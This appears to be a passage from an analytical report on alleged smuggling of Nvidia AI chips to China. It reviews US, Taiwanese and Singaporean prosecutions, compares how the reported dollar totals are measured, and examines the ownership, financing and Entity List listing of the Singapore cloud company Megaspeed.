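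An estate agency buying AI chips could make a seller suspicious. Ho may have realised this, because in May 2025 he tried to rename the company "Janford AI Solutions Realty", according to FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. But an odd company name only alerts a seller who is honest. If the charges are true, Raymond already knew where the chips were going, and whoever supplied him saw only an electronics company buying electronics.

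### Hao Global and the SANDKYAN label

The Texas case is easier to reconstruct because Hsu signed a plea agreement. He owned Hao Global LLC, which US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei called "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources" (Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). On 10 October 2025, Hsu and the company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities (Department of Justice, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*). Investigators called the case Operation Gatekeeper.

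The Wire China, a business news site, reconstructed the purchases from court documents. Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips for about $160 million from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. Two Chinese companies paid Hao Global through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan.

In October 2024 Hsu bought 60 baseboards, which are circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips, for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States. The real buyer was a company in Shenzhen, but the form named an American end user, which made the sale domestic, so Lenovo needed no export licence. In November a courier collected the boards in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

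Nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. The company told The Wire China that the deal was a standard domestic sale to a customer that had falsified its identity and paperwork. In the same article, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asks whether Lenovo should have checked more carefully. That seems a fair question about a $160 million deal with a company that owned almost nothing, although Lenovo did ask who the user was and Hsu lied.

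Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong, wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 more baseboards, costing $55.6 million in total. He said the user was an AI company in Thailand. Lenovo saw a deposit from an American customer, but Hao Global's bank could have seen from its records that the same sum had just arrived from Hong Kong.

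Fortune Global's ownership is unclear. On paper, one person named Wang Lei owns all of it. But The Wire China found that someone had set up its website with an email address belonging to Shengda, a Shenzhen data-centre logistics company, and that one of its suppliers had described Fortune Global in regulatory filings as a Shengda subsidiary. Shengda did not respond to the reporters, and Fortune Global's website disappeared after they got in touch. No court has tested these findings. Domain records and supplier filings can point to a chip buyer's real controller when the share register names only an individual.

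Hsu tried to export the first 32 of these boards through Atlanta in February 2025, but BIS agents detained the shipment. He then turned to a group of warehouses around New York. Fanyue Gong, who owned a small technology company in the city, allegedly ran a relabelling operation there through a group chat with 20 to 30 members. Workers covered or removed Nvidia's labels and put on new ones reading "SANDKYAN", the name of a company that does not exist. The export papers described the goods as generic computer parts.

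Unlike naming a false end user, relabelling disguised the goods themselves. An officer who opens a box of "adapters" and finds Nvidia's name on every board can tell that the declaration is false, but if the boards carry an unfamiliar brand, the officer has to recognise the hardware. Investigators found five shipments that had gone through the warehouses, and they say the goods then left for Canada. The Wire China reports that the goods probably went on to China.

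The scheme failed after someone told BIS in early May 2025 about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. BIS sent in an undercover agent and then quietly removed the chips. The group apparently thought thieves had taken them. On 20 May a person connected with Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million to get them back, provided a team could inspect them first.

Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre company, allegedly organised the inspectors and agreed that they should be told not to mention China. On 27 May the inspectors opened the SANDKYAN boxes and compared the boards with photographs of the same goods under Nvidia labels. Someone then wired the $1 million to an account that the government controlled. When three lorries came for the chips the next day, BIS agents detained the goods again.

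Prosecutors charged Yuan with conspiring to violate export law and Gong with conspiring to smuggle goods. Both have pleaded not guilty, and in June 2026 the judge delayed their trial. The court had set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026. The Department of Justice's $160 million figure covers chips that Hsu and others exported or tried to export. The government says it seized more than $50 million in Nvidia equipment and cash.

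### Earthmade Computer and ALX Solutions

Unlike Janford, Earthmade Computer had an obvious reason to order servers. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes it as a solution provider, a business that supplies and sets up computer systems for other companies. After an investigation by the FBI and others, the government arrested its owner, Greg Lui, in California on 1 October 2026. He faces charges of conspiracy to violate export law, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money. *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (Department of Justice, 2026) puts the value of the servers he is accused of smuggling at more than $300 million.

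Lui and others allegedly used Earthmade to buy restricted servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore (Prokerala's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026) gives the same dates). In one transaction, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. The documents named permitted users and destinations. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that, prosecutors say, neither Malaysia nor Singapore required a licence at the time, so the papers looked valid when the servers left.

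Between January and October 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies based in Malaysia. The payments looked unusual because shipping companies normally charge for moving servers and have little reason to buy them by the hundred. The two companies could have been paying on a customer's behalf, but someone who saw the transfers would have had grounds to ask who the customer was.

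The earlier case of ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California, involves a similar mismatch. According to the Department of Justice, prosecutors charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang in August 2025 with exporting controlled chips to China through the company between October 2022 and July 2025. The complaint covers at least 20 shipments, one of them falsely labelled, and PC Gamer puts the value of the chips at tens of millions of dollars.

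Investigators traced shipments to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. A freight forwarder arranges transport for other businesses, so its name on a form may reveal nothing about the final user. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Washington Times (2025), the companies ALX said it was exporting to never paid it. Its payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024.

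A customs officer could see the declared recipient and a bank could see the payer, but neither had a routine reason to compare the two. Investigators could compare them once they had both sets of records. They also seized the defendants' phones, which allegedly held messages about shipping chips through Malaysia to get around the law. Geng and Yang entered no pleas at their first court appearance. According to the Department of Justice, the judge ordered Geng released on a $250,000 bond, and the court scheduled both arraignments for 11 September 2025.

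### Super Micro and Company-1

In these smaller cases, an American buyer allegedly misled a supplier or worked with one. The largest case involves senior people at the manufacturer itself, the Californian server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). In March 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against three men connected with the company. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice-president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office; and Sun was a contractor and broker.

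The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. Prosecutors say Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and that they then went to the Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

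Company-1 was therefore a pass-through company, though not necessarily a shell. It rented warehouses, had executives and bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that it accounted for 5% of what Super Micro earned in that period.

Prosecutors say that Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that at least $510 million worth of servers assembled in the United States went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The second figure covers only a few weeks out of about two years, so the full amount diverted could be much larger. News reports often describe the whole $2.5 billion as diverted, but the sales total doesn't establish that, because Company-1 may have kept some servers or sold them lawfully.

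If prosecutors are right, the false paperwork served mainly to deceive Super Micro's own compliance staff. As Company-1's orders grew, the staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, to make it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

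The compliance staff's question was sensible because a company that runs its own servers needs somewhere to put them. The leases were evidence on paper of such a place, but the staff could verify this only by visiting.

### Dummy servers and a hair dryer

The defendants also allegedly prepared for inspections by placing thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at an audit. Prosecutors say these were dummies and that the real machines had already gone to China. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors also allege in the indictment that one auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

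Later that year the US Commerce Department arranged its own end-use check, a visit to confirm that exported goods are at their declared location. On 18 December, the day before the inspection, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and another broker in a warehouse. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, moved them onto dummy servers and boxes, and packed the dummies in Super Micro packaging. During the inspection, Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

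Counting boxes and reading serial numbers is a reasonable way to look for missing stock, but it works much less well when the people being inspected know about the visit in advance and can move the serial numbers. Switching on a random sample of machines would have exposed replicas that didn't work, but it would not have shown who was using real machines over a network.

The Department of Justice did not explain in its announcement what first led investigators to the scheme. The inspections produced unusually good evidence, however, because the warehouse cameras filmed the work on the dummies and each false answer to a federal officer was a possible offence in itself.

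Super Micro is not a defendant, as the company stressed on the day of the indictment in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (Supermicro, 2026). *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026) describes the company as a victim of schemes that deceived both federal authorities and its compliance team. The holds and audits support part of that account, but the accused included a founder who sat on the board, and the company earned a good deal of revenue from the sales in question. Super Micro's independent directors have opened their own investigation.

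### Willy Sun's guilty plea

Sun first pleaded not guilty, as did Liaw (Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling*). He changed his plea on 8 October 2026 and admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice (AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026)). The March indictment had three counts and did not include obstruction. Some accounts place the plea in November, probably because EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November.

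The agreement requires Sun to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York, and the court will sentence him on 8 September 2027. His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish what Liaw or Chang knew. If Sun testifies, defence lawyers will no doubt point out that he hopes for a shorter sentence.

Liaw maintains his not-guilty plea and is free on a $5 million bond. The court had planned his trial for November 2026, and his next court date is 3 May 2027. Chang has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026), and prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan. Constantin also reports Super Micro's August statement that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme.

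### Cases in Taiwan and Singapore

On 24 August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people, including Super Micro employees, with illegally selling AI servers to Chinese customers. Prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan, surnamed Zhang, the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. The case was the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over alleged illegal exports.

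The case concerns 130 servers with B300 chips, among Nvidia's most powerful. Prosecutors allege that 74 of them, or 57%, entered China. Because this is a count of machines, it can't be directly compared with the dollar figures in the American cases. Like the Super Micro indictment, the case involves people who worked for the companies that were supposed to check customers, and asking customers tougher questions does little good if an employee helps them write the answers.

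In early 2025, police in Singapore arrested several people on suspicion of fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would use servers made by Dell and Super Micro (Gao and Hawkins, 2025, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*). The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia. The law minister, K Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that the authorities did not know whether the servers had stayed there and had asked Malaysia and the United States for help. He said the servers might contain Nvidia chips but did not confirm it.

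Shanmugam said that the investigation began with an anonymous tip and that Singapore was not acting at another country's request. Charging fraud has a practical advantage because the case depends on what the buyer told the seller, and the seller's files are a good source of evidence for that. An American export case depends instead on where the goods were going, which can be hard to prove once they have passed through two countries.

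### The cases compared

The table lists the cases by the date of the first charges, arrests or guilty pleas.

| Case | Date | Goods | Value, and what it measures | Role of the company | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore fraud case | Early 2025 | Dell and Super Micro servers | Not stated | Buyers allegedly named false end users | Arrests; investigation continuing in March 2025 |
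| ALX Solutions, California | August 2025 | Controlled chips in at least 20 shipments | Tens of millions of dollars of chips | Exporter that allegedly named false recipients | Complaint against two people |
| Hao Global, Texas | October 2025 | H100 and H200 chips | $160 million of chips exported or attempted | Shell and front buyer | Hsu and company pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty, trial delayed in June 2026 |
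| Janford Realtor, Florida | November 2025 | 400 A100s exported; H100 systems and 50 H200s stopped | $3.89 million in wire transfers received | Alleged front buyer | Indictment of four people |
| Super Micro, New York | March 2026 | Servers with B200, H100 and H200 chips | $2.5 billion sold to Company-1, of which at least $510 million allegedly diverted | Alleged pass-through buyer | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large |
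| Keelung, Taiwan | August 2026 | 130 B300 servers, 74 allegedly sent to China | Not stated | Nvidia and Super Micro employees among the accused | Indictment of nine people |
| Earthmade Computer, California | September 2026 | Servers with controlled chips | More than $300 million of servers | Reseller and alleged front buyer | Lui arrested 1 October 2026 |

EconoTimes also mentions a decision "excluding key evidence" in one of five American prosecutions. It does not identify the case, the court or the evidence, so readers cannot judge how much the decision matters. In general, a judge can keep evidence from a jury if, for example, investigators obtained it through an unlawful search. Such a ruling can end a prosecution that depends on evidence from one phone or one warehouse, even if the accused committed the crime.

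A better-documented ruling in the Houston case, sometimes a source of confusion, settled what the defence could see and did not exclude any of the prosecution's evidence. Judge Kenneth Hoyt had told prosecutors to produce private White House communications about the decision to allow some Nvidia sales to China. In June 2026 he reversed himself and found that they had met their duty to share evidence with the defence without those records, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

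### The $974 million total

Press reports in late November 2026 put the value of smuggled chips in four American cases at about $974 million. The figure comes from Dennis, who added $510 million for Super Micro, $300 million for Earthmade, $160 million for Hao Global and $3.89 million for Janford. Dennis notes under a chart that these figures measure slightly different things. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) omits this warning and treats the sum as the value of chips traced to buyers in China.

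The figures differ substantially in what they measure. The Super Micro figure is the value of servers allegedly diverted in a few weeks, while the Earthmade figure is the value of servers over about two years. The Hao Global figure includes chips that agents stopped. The Janford figure is the money that the group received, regardless of what the chips were worth.

The three smaller cases total about $230 million if only money received is counted: $176 million for Earthmade, $50 million for Hao Global and $3.89 million for Janford. The Super Micro case has no comparable figure because Company-1's payments covered all the servers it bought, including any it did not divert.

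The total also includes some chips that never left the United States, so it is too high as a measure of what reached China. But it may be far too low for Company-1, and it leaves out ALX, Keelung and Singapore, so it is neither a minimum nor a maximum. Apart from the parts that Hsu and Sun have admitted, it rests on allegations.

### Hidden customers

In the American front-buyer cases, the person whom prosecutors accuse of running the company generally did own it. Ho and Li owned Janford, Hsu owned Hao Global and Lui owned Earthmade. A seller who checked an accurate ownership register would have found the right names but learned nothing about China. These buyers allegedly concealed the customer behind the order. Using a nominee, as Tamarind did, is therefore only one way to hide a customer, and it is not the usual one in the known American cases. Fortune Global comes closest to that arrangement,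 but it was further down the chain, where Lenovo had no reason to look.

The declared users were in the United States, Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore or elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and the rules at the time treated them all as low-risk. The licence requirement that BIS extended to Malaysia in November 2026 also covers Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States. Earthmade's paperwork would therefore no longer be enough on its own. Hao Global's first order might still get through, because Hsu claimed that the boards were staying in the United States.

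Sellers in these cases mostly saw orders and declarations, while the evidence of a Chinese customer was in bank transfers and private messages. In another case, from March 2026, Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong allegedly messaged a co-defendant, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA" (Department of Justice, 2026). When the co-defendant replied that others had already heard similar information, Zheng allegedly wrote that "no one can hold it as evidence".

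### The schemes that nobody detected

These cases probably make smugglers look more careless than they are, because a group that kept no chat logs and whose warehouse workers didn't talk would be less likely to appear in a court file. For the same reason, the cases can't support Faisal's conclusion that a shell company and a forged certificate "are no longer enough" to hide where chips end up. Any scheme that they did keep hidden would be missing from the list.

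Luck also played a part, since the Singapore investigation and the seizure in New Jersey both began with tips. Grunewald points out that the New Jersey informant could not expect a reward. Gregory Kehoe, the US attorney in the Janford case, told FOX 13 that he would be naive to call it an isolated incident.

The list is weighted towards schemes that operated at least partly in the United States, where BIS and the FBI can search warehouses and arrest suspects. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that many people had suspected smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore, and that the Hao Global case stood out because its route ran through the United States. American investigators would have far fewer chances to detect servers that went from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia and then to China.

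Charges also come well after the shipments. Prosecutors indicted Lui in September 2026 for shipments that allegedly took place in 2023 and 2024. A lack of cases about a newer chip or route may only mean that investigators have not finished.

Some schemes may stay out of court even after investigators find them. In December 2026 people inside the Commerce Department alleged that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, and his deputies had impeded investigations into Nvidia chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026). One source said that cases had "died inside Commerce", and investigators reportedly turned to the FBI instead. No court or inspector has ruled on these claims. If they are true, the number of prosecutions depends partly on what officials chose to pursue, so a year with few prosecutions would be poor evidence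 that there was little smuggling.

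## Megaspeed: a large chip buyer with unclear ownership

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. It had almost no revenue in 2023 but later became Nvidia's largest customer in the region, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The United States and Singapore are investigating the company. No charges against it had become public by late November 2026, so the evidence consists of registry filings, leaked business records and official statements.

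The Megaspeed case raises three separate questions, though news reports often call it a smuggling scandal. The first is whether someone moved Megaspeed's chips to China, which would have been an unlicensed reexport. The second is whether Chinese companies rented the chips while they stayed outside China, which US rules mostly did not cover until November 2026. The third is whether a Chinese company controlled Megaspeed, in which case suppliers needed a licence to sell it advanced chips at all. There is good evidence that a Chinese company's subsidiary agreed to rent computing power from Megaspeed, but the evidence on the other two questions is much weaker.

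### From 7Road to Swiftdata

The company began in September 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. In March 2023 it changed its name to Megaspeed, and Huang Le Limited took it over. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, who became Megaspeed's director and managing director that month. The shared name suggests that she owned Huang Le Limited, but doesn't prove it.

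This arrangement lasted eight months. In October 2023 a new company, Swiftdata, was registered in Singapore. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, became a director of Swiftdata on 31 October and of Megaspeed less than two weeks later, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), which spells his name Tan Yong Peng. In November Alice Huang's term as managing director ended and Swiftdata became Megaspeed's only shareholder. Registry records list Tan as the sole director of both companies, according to Liang's Straits Times report *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (2026).

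The reorganisation may have been a response to the headquarters requirement, which took effect on 17 November 2023, because a buyer owned by Swiftdata could present itself as Singaporean. The dates alone don't prove this, since companies change hands for many reasons.

A seller could have looked up all of this in Singapore's registry, but not whether those named were acting for someone else. Tamarind's supplier would also have seen a single local director, though that similarity does not make Tan a nominee.

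### The unit at Midview City

In April 2026 Swiftdata moved its registered address from an office building in Jurong East to a unit in Midview City, a business complex. Liang went there on 11 November and found no sign of the company. Other tenants said an interior design firm used the unit. The firm's co-founder said it had been the unit's sole occupier for more than four years, and that he did not know Swiftdata or Megaspeed. He thought someone must have used the address without telling him.

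The address may have an ordinary explanation. Khloe Ng Wei Shi, the company secretary of both Swiftdata and Megaspeed, holds the same post at the design firm and at a holding company at the same address. She could have registered one client at another's premises for convenience. It is still a strange address for the parent of a company with billions of dollars in assets, though a seller who looked it up would have found a real unit in a business park.

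Megaspeed's own registered office is in Ocean Financial Centre, a tower in the business district. Reporters saw no activity there in October 2025, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). A quiet head office is weak evidence that a cloud company is a shell, because its machines are elsewhere. Megaspeed was not a shell company, since it had seven foreign subsidiaries in 2024, along with revenue and data-centre contracts, but Swiftdata looks much more like one.

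### The accounts and the clean audits

Megaspeed's filings for its first two years under the new name, in US dollars, show how quickly it grew:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $32.9 million | Almost $3 billion |
| Total liabilities | $22.9 million | Almost $3 billion |
| Revenue | Almost zero | $294.3 million |
| Loss after tax | $21,283 | $20 million |

The owners had put in very little of this money. At the end of 2023, assets exceeded liabilities by about $10 million, which matches the $10 million in cash that Megaspeed raised from financing that year. The 2024 loss would have wiped that out unless someone added capital. Debts and other obligations, such as unpaid supplier bills, loans or customers' advance payments, therefore funded nearly all of the $3 billion in assets. Anyone who provides billions to a company with $10 million of its own money can greatly influence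 it without owning any shares.

Megaspeed's auditors gave it unqualified opinions, the most favourable kind, which means they thought the accounts gave a fair picture of the company's finances. To reach that view, an auditor might check that the servers exist and that the company has recorded its debts. The opinions do not cover who owns or controls the parent company, who logs in to the servers or whether anyone needed an export licence. Megaspeed has not published its accounts for 2025, the year of several of its largest known deals.

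### The $13.3 billion in agreements

Bloomberg calculated that Megaspeed's affiliates imported Nvidia hardware worth at least $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) gives a range of $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion and counts more than 136,000 chips. That works out to about $35,000 a chip, including surrounding equipment.

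A much larger figure, $13.3 billion, comes from AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters story whose headline gives the amount in Singapore dollars. Reuters reviewed records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. Reuters cautions in a companion article, The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), that the total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions. It could not establish which deals went ahead, who used all the equipment or whether anyone obtained any US licences that might have been needed.

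One pair of entries shows the overlap. Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips for $547 million. A separate customer agreement, worth $445 million, covers 2,248 "computing modules". The identical numbers suggest that Megaspeed bought the servers from a supplier and then rented them to a customer. If so, the total counts the same machines twice, at a combined value of almost $1 billion.

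Speedmatrix placed its largest hardware orders with Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company that the United States put on the Entity List in 2023. (BIS has suspended its rule on affiliates of listed companies until 10 January 2027, according to Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).)

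| Order from Aivres | Units | Value | Value per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 2,362 | $578 million | $245,000 |
| H200 servers | 2,248 | $547 million | $243,000 |
| H100 servers | 1,088 | $265 million | $244,000 |
| H200 servers | 818 | About $199 million | $243,000 |
| GB300 modules, July 2025 | 249 | $804 million | $3.2 million |
| Components for those modules | Not stated | $136 million | Not applicable |

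These orders total about $2.5 billion. The first four are for ordinary servers, which usually hold eight chips each. The GB300 is one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell products, and at $3.2 million each, the GB300 modules are probably complete racks with 72 chips. Megaspeed's staff seem to have used "module" for both sizes of machine, so adding up modules across entries would be meaningless.

In May 2025 Megaspeed recorded a seven-year, $897 million agreement with YTL DC South for 96 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia. It also had smaller Malaysian leases with Bridge Data Centres ($122 million), GDS ($66 million) and Brightray Science ($53 million). Its Thai subsidiary agreed to buy parts for 85 racks of Blackwell servers at a site in Bangkok. Unlike the leases that prosecutors call fake in the Super Micro case, the Malaysian leases name well-known data-centre operators, which investigators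 can ask to confirm them.

### Alibaba's deposits and the rented machines

Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, appears in the records more often than any other customer. Apex did little to hide its connection to Alibaba. Its registered address is Lazada One, a building that Alibaba and its shopping subsidiary Lazada lease.

Two entries from March 2025 amend an agreement for computing power that runs until March 2028. One is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 modules, and the other is $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems. Reuters calls the second a deposit in one article and an order in the other. Both work out to about $3.45 million per unit. Four months later, Speedmatrix agreed to pay Aivres $3.2 million for each GB300 module, or about $3.8 million with the extra components. If both entries are deposits, Apex's deposits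 were roughly equal to the full price of the hardware it planned to rent.

Cloud customers don't usually do this, since a provider normally raises the money for its machines and recovers it from rent. In June 2024 Speedmatrix had also pledged specified computer and network equipment to Apex as security for its obligations. Cheong and Liang found that the pledge was still active on 11 November 2026. Any careful lender would want similar security from such a young company. But if the pledge covers restricted servers, Apex would probably have needed a US licence to take possession of them, because its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

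Culper Research, a short-seller, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have sent billions of dollars through Apex to finance Megaspeed's purchases. Culper would profit if Nvidia's share price fell, so it had a reason to interpret the facts in the worst light. But the pledge and the deposits fit its account. Reuters has also reported that Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia.

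None of this shows that Alibaba's engineers used the machines. Reuters found nothing in the documents that identified the end users or showed whether Chinese companies had remote access. But some services were probably running by late 2024, because Apex's entries for that period include monthly agreements worth $14 million to $16 million each, and Megaspeed had $294 million in revenue that year.

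If Apex only rented machines in Malaysia, it may have broken no US rule at the time. The legal position is less clear if Megaspeed bought the chips on Apex's behalf, because the 2023 rules were also meant to curb such purchases. Alibaba disputes the US listing of Apex and says the company never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. This denial addresses the smuggling allegation, but not how much computing power Apex rented or for whom.

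### The investigation and the November 2026 listing

In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave the first detailed official timeline. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang. The departments don't say whether Nvidia acted before or after the visit, or what the agents found. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

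Singapore's police confirmed in October 2025 that they were investigating Megaspeed for "suspected breaches of our domestic laws". Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its police can act only on a local offence, such as fraud. Its home affairs ministry said in October 2026 that the inquiry was continuing, but that Singapore had not investigated Alice Huang. In November the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he did not want companies to use Singapore to get around American controls.

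On 23 November 2026 BIS announced that it was adding seven companies to the Entity List:

- in Singapore, Megaspeed, Swiftdata and Apex
- in Malaysia, Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International
- in Thailand, Megaspeed (Thailand)

"PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company, so one of the Malaysian entries may be Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. The licence requirement covers everything subject to the US export regulations, and applications face a presumption of denial. BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not say any diversion had taken place.

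By then, about 17 months had passed since Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. A supplier that checked the Entity List during that period would have found none of the seven names and might not have known about Nvidia's decision either.

### Orders after Nvidia's no-sell decision

The order for 249 GB300 modules is dated July 2025, the month after Nvidia's decision. Speedmatrix seems to have placed it to fulfil a supplementary agreement with Apex. The agreement, another of Apex's entries, is worth $1.1 billion and adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity, due by 28 February 2026. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. Dividing 44,820 by 249 gives exactly 180, which is Nvidia's rating in petaflops for a GB300 rack doing 16-bit arithmetic without shortcuts such as skipping zeros. The match could be a coincidence.

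Aivres may never have delivered them. The records are internal approvals, and one dated July could concern a purchase the companies had negotiated earlier. If Aivres did deliver, it might have used stock it already had, or bought new chips from Nvidia without naming the customer. Commerce had asked Nvidia for its indirect sales as well as its direct ones, so investigators were evidently aware of this possibility. Matching the serial numbers of Nvidia's shipments to Aivres after June 2025 with those of machines in Malaysia would do much to settle these questions.

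In December 2026, about 17 months after the order, Nvidia told Reuters that it was still vetting Aivres and had no plans to supply it.

Megaspeed was still planning to expand in August 2025, when it recorded a proposed $781 million deal with Computility Technology for a 100-megawatt facility in Malaysia, due in two phases during 2026. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, which presumably expected to get chips for the facility elsewhere.

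### The Blackwell rack in Shanghai

The most specific evidence about chips in China concerns the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data centre that Bloomberg links to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. Two Chinese companies installed Blackwell equipment there. *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in a Shanghai Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of them, Shanghai Shuoyao, listed a GB300 rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). The loan papers gave the rack's serial number, which Bloomberg looked up in a public warranty database.

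*Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that the serial number led to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese hardware maker. Megaspeed's known GB300 order was with Aivres, so this rack probably did not come from that order. Megaspeed may have had other suppliers, or someone else may have bought the rack. *Nvidia chips found in Chinese datacenter linked to Alice Huang* (The Brussels Times, 2026) says it is still unclear how the equipment reached China.

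Shuoyao acknowledges doing business with Megaspeed, describing their ties as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", but does not acknowledge that Megaspeed supplied the rack. The loan is also puzzlingly large, at about four times what Speedmatrix agreed to pay for a GB300 module. Shuoyao may have pledged other assets too, or restricted hardware may be worth far more in China.

Faisal calls this the first hard evidence that Nvidia's most powerful chips reached China. Bloomberg claimed only that it had established for the first time that the chips were at a Chinese site connected to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. Prosecutors in Taiwan had already alleged in August that 74 servers with Blackwell chips entered China. The Shanghai rack is strong evidence that at least one restricted machine reached China, because the owner had no obvious reason to invent a serial number for its bank, but we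 can infer little from it about what happened to Megaspeed's 136,000 chips.

Malaysia is checking whether any chips left the country improperly. On 13 November 2026 its trade ministry denied that it had ever cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, according to *Malaysia checks AI chip re-exports, denies clearing Megaspeed* (Tan, 2026). Officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix kept its servers, but the ministry said these visits were routine. Malaysia does not require a permit to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required one to export or reexport high-performance American AI chips, or to send them through the country. Chips that left before then needed no permit, so the ministry may have to rely on customs declarations to find them.

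### Who ran Megaspeed

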